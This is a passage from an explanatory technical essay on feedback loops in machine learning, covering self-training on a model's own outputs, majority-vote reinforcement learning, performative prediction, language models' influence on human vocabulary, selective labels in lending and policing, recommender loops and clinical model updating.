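Part of this benefit may be simply that checking prevents damage. Adapala (2025), in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, had a small language model summarise scientific papers and then train on its own summaries for five rounds. One version of the loop kept nearly all its training to summaries that scored above a threshold on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference summary. The paper reports a 6.6% improvement, but measures it from a dip after the first round. These are the scores on held-out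 papers:

| Training data | ROUGE-L after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1746 |
| Summaries that passed the filter | 0.1746 |
| All summaries | 0.1684 |
| Randomly chosen summaries | 0.1672 |

On this measure, filtering only restored the model's original score. Two other automatic measures rose slightly above the original model's scores, but the test set had just 50 papers. The filter also used outside evidence, since ROUGE-L compares output with a reference text. So the experiment supports checking outputs against something the model didn't write, but doesn't show that selection works without such a check.

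### Improvement from the model's own votes

Some models improve on benchmarks when the only reward comes from themselves, which seems to contradict the bottom row of the list of signals. Such results are less common than the term "self-improvement" suggests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as improvement without continuous human supervision. This definition allows teacher models, verifiers and separately trained reward models, all of which can supply outside evidence.

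The method of Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, has none of these. The model answers each test question 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. It then uses reinforcement learning on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. The model never sees the correct answers, but it does practise on the same questions that the researchers later use to test it. Accuracy changed as follows:

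| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

These gains are large, at least in mathematics. But the vote depends only on the weights, the question and random numbers, so by the information test it can't add any information about the correct answer beyond what the weights already contain. The gains must therefore come from information already in the weights that a typical single answer doesn't show.

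Suppose it gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six others 10% of the time. It draws two answers and trains on them only if they agree. Each answer's new probability is then its old one squared, rescaled so that the total is 100%:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 40% | 73% | 98% |
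| Each of the six others | 10% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

If the most common answer is correct, accuracy rises from 40% to 98% with no new information. Huang and colleagues have analysed this effect, which is called sharpening. Voting among 64 attempts has the same effect, but more strongly. If the correct answer is one of the other six, however, its probability falls from 10% to 0.4%.

Sharpening also stops once all the attempts agree, because they all earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models ended up more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. In one run on competition problems, the majority vote itself became more accurate during training, so later rounds had better targets. Practice on questions where the vote was right may have taught the model to apply methods it already knew to other questions, and training on one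 benchmark did raise scores on others. So the first vote isn't the limit of what the weights contain, though nobody can measure that limit directly.

### When the majority is wrong

More votes make the majority steadier without making it correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two kinds of error. For a question with two possible answers, let *ρ* be the probability that a single attempt is right. If *ρ* is above one half, the chance that *m* attempts produce a wrong majority is at most

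$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

If *ρ* is below one half, the same expression limits the chance of a *right* majority. With 65 votes, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a correct majority about 95% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time gets it about 5%. With 301 votes, the figures are above 99.9% and below 0.1%.

An operator can't tell from the votes alone which of the two models they have. Wang and colleagues conclude that a confident but wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision. They therefore address only close votes, which could easily have gone differently, by making training more cautious on them. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't protect against an error that nearly every attempt repeats.

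Three other papers support this view. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes stricter requirements for counting an answer as correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards every minority answer, including correct ones, and that on hard problems the correct answer is often not the most frequent. Both suggest ways to make better use of the model's own answers, but neither adds outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds it by checking answers with an external tool. The paper illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes from round to round, and how these checks can break the cycle.

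In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, accuracy under majority-vote training rose for four rounds and then fell. Sharpening can explain both the rise and the fall. Training first brings out answers the model mostly gets right, and later strengthens the mistakes it makes consistently.

### Random rewards and remembered answers

A model's scores can rise even when its rewards have no connection to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on majority votes, cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues that reports improvement under such spurious rewards. In the extreme case, a coin flip decides which of the model's own randomly sampled answers to reward. Small training steps then cancel out on average, so the rewards can't steer the model towards correct answers. If accuracy still rises, the cause must lie in the model or the training algorithm. For example, practical algorithms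 limit how much one update can change an answer's probability, and these limits may favour habits the model already has. Accuracy goes up if one of those habits is a good way to solve mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues also cite later work by Wu and colleagues on another possible explanation for the higher scores, memorisation and contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's original training data. Training that makes the model recall them more reliably will raise its score without making it better at new problems. A random reward is a useful control because, if it raises the score nearly as much as a supposedly informative reward, the score is poor evidence that the model learned from that reward.

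The same doubt applies to majority-vote training, because the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were public before the Qwen2.5 models came out. Zuo and colleagues tested several model families, partly in response to Shao and colleagues, and most improved, although Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. A quirk of one family is therefore unlikely to explain all the gains, but other developers could have trained on the same public problems. A cleaner test would use problems written after the model's training cutoff.

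Either way, the gains come from something already in the weights, which lack many of the facts a deployed system needs. Suppose the support assistant still gives the old 30-day refund period in 95 of every 100 drafts. A vote among its drafts will choose 30 days almost every time, and training on the result will eliminate the five correct drafts. An employee who has read the memo about the new policy could reject the 95 wrong drafts and train the assistant on the five correct ones.

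## What if the model changes the world it learns from?

A deployed prediction can change the outcome it predicts, an effect that researchers call performativity. A system that retrains on such outcomes is partly learning about its own influence, even when the data accurately record what happened and don't depend on what a user or another model thought of an output.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

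*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic forecast can be self-defeating, because when an app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast can also be self-defeating, since it may prompt measures against the disease that make the forecast appear wrong.

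Self-fulfilling predictions make a mistaken model look right. Retraining can be dangerous when predictions are self-defeating, because they make a good model look wrong. If mechanics replace every vibrating bearing that a maintenance model flags, the new data contains no failures, and the next version stops flagging vibration as a risk. Bearings then fail, and the version after that flags vibration again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same pattern, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 forever.

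The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that effects like these made accurate economic forecasting impossible, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. For example, suppose a road has a 60-minute delay when no delay is forecast, and each minute of forecast delay diverts enough drivers to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 60 minutes leads to a delay of 30, and a forecast of 30 leads to 45, but a forecast of 40 leads to 40. If an operator used each day's delay as the next day's forecast, the forecasts would gradually converge on 40 minutes.

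### A stable model and an optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. An operator can check stability by retraining, but optimality is harder to check because there is no data from models that nobody has deployed.

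Their example is a biased coin, but it works equally well for clicks. Suppose a website has two kinds of video. If it predicted 50% for both, visitors would click on the better kind 60% of the time and the worse kind 40% of the time. The site gives more prominent positions to videos with higher predictions, so each percentage point added to a prediction adds 0.3 points to the actual click rate. If the model predicts 50% + *θ* for the better kind and 50% − *θ* for the worse, the better kind's click rate is 50% + *μ* + *εθ*, with *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.3. At the stable point, the prediction equals the click rate:

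$$\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \approx 0.143.$$

The expected squared error, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0, is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} = 0.25.$$

| Model | Prediction for the better kind | Actual click rate | Expected squared error |
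|---|---|---|---|
| First model, trained on neutral data | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model exaggerates, yet it has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes visitors more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits the current data better, while steering moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. "Optimal" is therefore misleading for an operator who wants adaptation. The stable model describes today's clicks correctly, but 4.3 percentage points of its prediction come from the site's own influence.

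Retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence is small enough. Let *ε* now be the general limit on how far the data can move when the model's weights change by one unit. Let *L* measure how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the training loss, and let *γ* be the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how quickly the loss must rise as the weights move away from their best values. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most *εL*/*γ*. If this is below 1, every starting point leads to the same stable model. They also show that retraining can fail to converge without any one of their assumptions.

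The stable and optimal models are also close together when the model has little influence on the world. If *ε* were 0.05 in the click example, the stable model would predict 60.5% and the optimal model 61.1%. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that a stable model can in general be far from optimal, and they develop methods that directly minimise the error after deployment.

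Accuracy is a poor guide when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an operator can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. But he also shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a music service's promotion is so influential that each song becomes a hit with exactly the probability the service predicts. If the service predicts 50% for every song, its predictions are perfectly calibrated but give listeners no information. It could instead predict 100% for half the songs and 0% for the rest, and every prediction would come true even if it picked the halves at random.

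### Retraining when the influence is strong

Hardt doesn't require the influence to be small. He assumes instead that part of every outcome has nothing to do with the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives prominent positions to those with high predictions. The expected watch time is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \alpha f^* + \beta f,$$

where *f* is the deployed prediction and *f*\* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality. The numbers *α* and *β* give the strength of each. A positive *β* means that predictions fulfil themselves, and a negative one means that they defeat themselves.

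At each update, the platform chooses a new prediction *a* for each video. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty *δ* on large predictions. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is

$$(a - \alpha f^* - \beta f_t)^2 + \delta a^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + *δ*)*a* = *αf*\* + *βf*<sub>t</sub>, so

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The prediction stops changing at

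$$f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*.$$

Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update shows how the remaining error changes:

$$f_t - f_\delta = \left(\frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\right)^t (f_0 - f_\delta).$$

The error therefore shrinks to zero exactly when |*β*| < 1 + *δ*. This holds even if the platform shows some kinds of video far more often than others, as long as it keeps showing every kind.

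With *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9 and no penalty, as in the earlier example of users who slightly prefer short replies, the predictions settle at *f*\*. The error falls to a tenth of its initial size in about 22 rounds, since 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.1. With weekly retraining, that would take about five months.

If *β* rises to 1.2, retraining without a penalty diverges. Predictions that start at zero become 0.1*f*\*, then 0.22*f*\*, and after 20 rounds nearly 19*f*\*. Any error in the starting model also grows by 20% a round, so it goes on distorting the ranking. Hardt suggests a penalty of twice *β*, which is 2.4 here. The error then shrinks by almost two thirds each round, and the predictions settle at 0.1/2.2, or about 0.045 of *f*\*. For three videos with *f*\* equal to 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the results are:

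| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time from quality alone (*αf*\*) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *β* = 0.9, no penalty: predicted and actual | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| *β* = 1.2, *δ* = 2.4: predicted | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| *β* = 1.2, *δ* = 2.4: actual | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Every row ranks the videos in the same order, but the sizes differ. Without the penalty, the predictions are accurate but ten times what quality alone would produce. With the penalty, they are less than a third of the actual watch times. A platform that only needs a ranking can use either result. It can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which Hardt shows will recover the right direction for any positive *β*.

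The ranking is reliable only if predictions influence every item equally. Suppose quality contributes 0.2 to one video's watch time and 0.1 to another's, but *β* is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, perhaps because the second video's audience follows recommendations more readily. Without a penalty, the two videos settle at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the worse video ranks higher. Any penalty above 0.3 restores the right order in this example, but the platform would need to know how *β* varies to choose a large enough penalty.

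### Estimating the influence from two updates

An operator can sometimes calculate *β* without waiting for the predictions to settle. Subtracting one update from the next removes the stable signal:

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_{t+1} - f_t).$$

Suppose there is no penalty and three successive models predict 5, 4.6 and 4.24 for the same item. The predictions change by −0.4 and then by −0.36, so *β* = 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. The stable part of the outcome is 4.6 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.1, and the predictions will settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The stable part is the more useful number because it is what the outcome would be if the model had no influence, and the operator can use it to undo the double counting.

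Unfortunately, the calculation assumes that nothing else changed between updates, and the usual reason for continual learning is that the world keeps changing. If *β* stays at 0.9 but the stable part *s* changes, then without a penalty

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \beta\,(f_{t+1} - f_t) + (s_{t+1} - s_t).$$

If *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 before the second update, the third prediction is 4.34 instead of 4.24. The operator would calculate *β* = 0.65 and a stable part of 1.35, nearly seven times its true new value. If *s* rises to 0.5, the estimate of *β* becomes −0.1, which makes a strongly self-fulfilling loop look slightly self-defeating. A model with no influence would also produce the original sequence of 5, 4.6 and 4.24 if people's behaviour declined that way by itself. Hardt says that the changes in the predictions no longer isolate *β* without further assumptions about how the world and its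 response to the model evolve.

Limited data adds to the problem. If sampling error typically shifts each retrained prediction by 0.05, the estimate of *β* in this example has a typical error of about 0.18, enough to turn 0.9 into 1.08, a value at which the loop would diverge. The estimate also becomes less reliable as the predictions settle, because the changes it compares get smaller.

An operator can separate the two causes by deliberately varying the predictions. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary drift detectors can show that the data has changed but not whether the model caused the change. Their method divides cases into groups, gives each group an arbitrary label for a set period, and then swaps the labels. If similar cases become more or less common depending on the label, the predictions are affecting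 the data. The method worked well in simulations, although it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect on the data. Another drawback is that real people would receive predictions that ignore what the operator knows about them.

### Where the stable-signal result breaks down

The music service has no stable signal. Its outcomes follow its predictions exactly, so *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, and retraining keeps whatever ranking it started with. More often there is some signal, but an operator can't infer that from predictions having settled.

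Hardt's result also depends on how people respond to predictions. It covers linear responses and some others, including S-shaped ones, if the training method matches the curve. But suppose most people adopt a habit only after seeing it in more than half of a system's outputs, so that 10% of people show the habit below that level and 90% above it. A system that starts with the habit in 20% of its outputs then settles at 10%, and one that starts at 60% settles at 90%. Both outcomes are stable, and the starting model determines which one the operator gets.

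With finite data, predictions fluctuate around the fixed point instead of reaching it. Perdomo and colleagues show that large enough samples keep them close, but the sample size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt gives a more practical result for updates that use one example at a time, showing that predictions still converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. With steps of constant size, some error remains, and it can be large when *β* is close to 1 + *δ*.

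The most important premise for continual learning is that *f*\* stays independent of the model. Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory assumes something similar, namely that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. People have memories, so this is often false. Wei and colleagues let tastes drift towards the model in their theory of curated training, and a small change to Hardt's first case shows what such drift does here. Keep *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.9, but let *f*\* move a tenth of the way towards the current prediction each round:

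$$f_{t+1} = 0.1\,f^*_t + 0.9\,f_t, \qquad f^*_{t+1} = 0.9\,f^*_t + 0.1\,f_t.$$

Adding the two equations shows that *f* + *f*\* never changes. The gap between *f* and *f*\* shrinks by 20% a round. If the model starts at 5 and people start at 1, both end at 3. A model that started at −3 would bring the same people to −1.

In the first case, people who originally wanted 1 now want 3, and the model predicts 3. A survey would confirm that the model is right. The two-step calculation doesn't detect the shift either. The first three predictions, 5, 4.6 and 4.28, give *β* = 0.8 and correctly forecast that the model will settle at 3, but they don't show what people originally wanted. An operator could learn that only from a record made before deployment, or from people whom the model hadn't influenced.

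### When people adopt the model's words

The best evidence that something like this happens comes from language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened for unscripted conversation. For each word ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

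An experiment with 496 people tested the cause more directly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the test came minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

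Two other studies found similar shifts, but the cause is less clear. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of unscripted podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, while synonyms showed no clear overall change. They note that the models may not have started the trend. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, tracked the 20 words that a GPT model overused most in each language. In news writing, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, and their use rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles, so this is weaker evidence that people changed their own habits.

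Despite these shifts, people seem to copy only a small part of a model's overuse of certain words. When Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete 100,000 English news sentences, "emphasize" appeared in the measured part of 5,180 completions, compared with 16 of the human originals. Yet Anderson and colleagues found that podcast speakers used the word about 4% less after 2022. The comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different kinds of language and most speakers heard far more from people than from models. Still, it suggests *β* for vocabulary is well below 1, which makes a runaway loop unlikely.

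The influence can also change direction. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so we can't separate the two explanations from the podcasts alone. Either way, a constant *β* would describe this history badly.

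The rise in how often people say "meticulous" has lasted, so a model that now learns the word's frequency is following real evidence about current speech. The amplification happened earlier, when people copied an older model's preference for the word. New human text is still valuable for training, because people write about events and products that no model has described. The podcast researchers conclude that human language is no longer an "independent external anchor" for training, which is too sweeping if they mean that such text has lost its value. But where people have copied habits from earlier models, adding human text to the training data pulls a new model towards usage that those models have already changed.

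## What if the model decides which outcomes are recorded?

A model can distort its training data by determining which outcomes are recorded, even if it doesn't change anybody's words or behaviour. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when earlier decisions determine which ones can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

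### The loans nobody made

A lender can be missing many more outcomes than it has recorded. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, an American online lender. In the 2012 data, 53,367 of 390,644 applications led to a loan, and 8,644 of those borrowers, or 16%, defaulted. From these records alone, the default rate if every applicant had received a loan could be anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

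Lenders try to narrow this range with reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes several versions, which generally require assuming that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. Crook and Banasik tested such an assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). In the LendingClub files, even the loan amounts aren't directly comparable, because an issued loan may list an amount the lender reduced, while a rejected application lists the full amount requested.

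A lender's influence on who applies can add to the problem of missing outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the two effects together and calls training only on accepted applicants a "naive solution". Its alternative also uses the features of rejected applicants, from which the lender can learn who is applying but not who would have repaid.

When outcomes are recorded only for the cases a model approves, the resulting "selective labels" can reveal mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections. Suppose a bank lends to a group only if at least 85% of its borrowers repay, and it judges each group by its first 20 loans. A group with a true repayment rate of 90% has a 13% chance of falling below the threshold. The bank then stops lending to that group, so it gets no new evidence to correct the mistake. A group with a true rate of only 80% has a 41% chance of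 meeting the threshold, but the bank keeps lending to it and later defaults reveal the error. Testing the model on past borrowers won't reveal the unfair rejections, because the rejected group is also missing from the test data.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

The bank's mistake persists without growing, but a mistake can grow when a system gathers more records wherever it already has many. Predictive policing software may do this when it uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with a variant of the Pólya urn used earlier to describe generated data.

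One officer covers two areas. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of balls, and *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. If the two chances are equal, the share of patrols settles at a random value, as in the earlier urn. If they differ, new records arrive on average in the ratio

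$$\frac{\text{new records from B}}{\text{new records from A}} = \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}\cdot\frac{n_B}{n_A}.$$

Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The ratio of B's new records to A's is then always 1.1 times the ratio in the existing records, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B. Their goal was to send patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean 52% to B.

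"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. On average, the numbers follow

$$\frac{n_B(t)}{n_B(0)} = \left(\frac{n_A(t)}{n_A(0)}\right)^{\lambda_B/\lambda_A}.$$

If each area starts with 100 records and the officer makes one patrol a day, B's share takes more than 350 years to reach 60%. For B to take over within an operator's lifetime, the areas would have to differ more in crime, or the model would have to drop old records sooner.

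Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the next with 379. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, so the first area should have received 57% of patrols. In the main simulation each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate the reliance on recent crime of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used. The urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area. They report similar results without forgetting, but the model's average path shows that the drift is then much slower:

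| Share of patrols to the first area | Start | 1 year | 1,000 days | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping every record | 62% | 66% | 70% | 76% |
| Forgetting 1% of records a day | 62% | 76% | 94% | Over 99% |

Discarding old data helps a continual learner follow a changing world, but here it also speeds up the feedback loop, because the latest skewed records make up a larger share of the remaining data.

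Crimes that residents report reduce the error because they reach the record without a patrol. If reported and discovered incidents carry equal weight, the urn's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 57%. This estimate depends on residents in both areas reporting crime at the true rate.

### Correcting for where the officers went

The software sends the officer to A with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> = *n*<sub>A</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>), so the expected number of records from A each day is *q*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub>. Giving each discovered incident a weight of 1/*q*<sub>A</sub> cancels the effect of the patrols:

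$$q_A \times \lambda_A \times \frac{1}{q_A} = \lambda_A.$$

The same calculation for B gives *λ*<sub>B</sub>, so the weighted records build up in proportion to crime. Survey statisticians have used this correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952.

Suppose an officer spends 90 of 100 days in place A and 10 in place B, and finds a crime on 10% of the days in each. The log contains nine incidents from A and one from B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there (0.9 and 0.1) gives ten for both.

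Ensign and colleagues obtain the same balance by discarding records at random. They keep an incident from A with probability *q*<sub>B</sub> and one from B with probability *q*<sub>A</sub>. In the example, this would keep an average of 0.9 incidents from each area and discard more than 80% of the log. An operator can do this by changing only the prediction software's input.

With the correction, the urn model of Oakland approached the right share. The researchers then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself. Its allocations varied widely from run to run without the correction. Adding the correction made them vary around the right value, though they remained noisy.

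The correction requires several things to be true:

- The software chooses patrols at random with known probabilities, and every area has some chance of a visit. If officers always go to the top-ranked area, the other one has a probability of zero and no weight can bring back its missing records.
- Officers discover crime at a rate that matches the true rate. If they search people more readily in one area, the weighted records will reproduce that habit.
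- Crime rates stay constant and do not respond to patrols.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might fail if the crime that is discovered or reported stops tracking the true rate. This limitation is serious because the weights remove only the bias caused by where officers go, not the bias caused by what they do there.

### What a recommender never shows

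A recommender system, which picks videos or products for each user, has the same gap. It learns whether people click on what it shows them but learns little about the rest of the catalogue.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived each round, and every user chose one item, influenced by its position in the recommendations. The researchers compared six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy. The recommenders either trained once, after 50 rounds, or began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90.

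The similarity between two users was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. When a recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random and ideal ones made users more alike than their tastes justified, without any added benefit to them. Users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Since tastes were fixed, the added similarity came from what users saw and what the system then recorded.

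*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also simulates a user whose tastes change. The user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and interest in an item rose after a click and fell after a non-click. Averaged over 30 runs, interests drifted fastest under a recommender that always chose the items with the strongest effect on the user, and slowest under random recommendations. All the non-random systems soon narrowed their recommendations to five items.

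When a recommender knew the user's interests exactly, adding a little noise to its ranking made them drift faster, because it turned up items for which interest reinforced itself more strongly. More noise slowed the drift. A steadily growing catalogue helped systems that explored, but not those that simply picked the current favourites. Jiang and colleagues built runaway interests into the simulation, so it is useful for comparing recommenders but isn't evidence that real tastes behave this way.

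Newer simulations give conflicting results on how recommenders affect the variety of each person's choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the feedback loop broadened what each person bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that each person's variety shrank over time with every recommender and dataset tested. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the initial level of variety, not the later decline. Measurements taken soon after launch could therefore look reassuring even if variety falls in the long run.

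Evidence from real platforms is scarcer, which *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* attributes to restricted access, short observation periods and poor reproducibility. One exception is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large field experiment on a "sleep reminder". It interprets the reminder as "forced exploration" that gives the system new data, allowing it to correct mistaken estimates of what users like. If that is right, the platform's usual recommendations had not been producing the data needed to correct those estimates.

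Platforms normally test a new recommender with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and the rest to the old one. But if both versions train on the same log, each learns from the other's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites a field experiment on a production-scale recommender that demonstrated the resulting error, called symbiosis bias. For example, a version that explores may get worse results while it finds good items, and the other version can then learn from those discoveries without the same loss in performance.

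A system can also learn something false from a log it shares with another version. Suppose one version recommends umbrellas only when it rains, and a second version has no weather data. From the combined log, the second version learns that people often click on umbrellas, so it shows them on sunny days. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) demonstrates this kind of error in a simulation. Training each version on its own log removes the error but leaves each with less data.

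Even with separate logs, a small test differs from a full launch. If 1% of users receive the new version, creators still make videos to suit the system that the other 99% use. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that such a test can miss benefits that appear only after creators and users adapt. By the same reasoning, the test can also miss harms that build up through the feedback loop.

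### Warnings that erase their own evidence

Hospitals usually record what happens to patients whether or not a model flags them. But treatment after a warning can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, as replacing the vibrating bearings did in the maintenance example. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would die without extra treatment, and doctors save 40 of those 50. The hospital records ten deaths, so a retrained model may put the risk for such patients at 10% instead of 50%.

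The new figure is correct only as long as doctors keep treating these patients as high-risk. As *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains, the old score was one of the causes of the outcomes in the data, and replacing it removes that cause.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), estimated the possible damage using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They simulated doctors using predictive models, varying how often the doctors acted on a warning and how well the treatment worked. They set every model to catch 90% of the patients at risk and then measured specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. When the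 death model was created after the hospital had started using a kidney-injury model, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No updating method worked in every setting.

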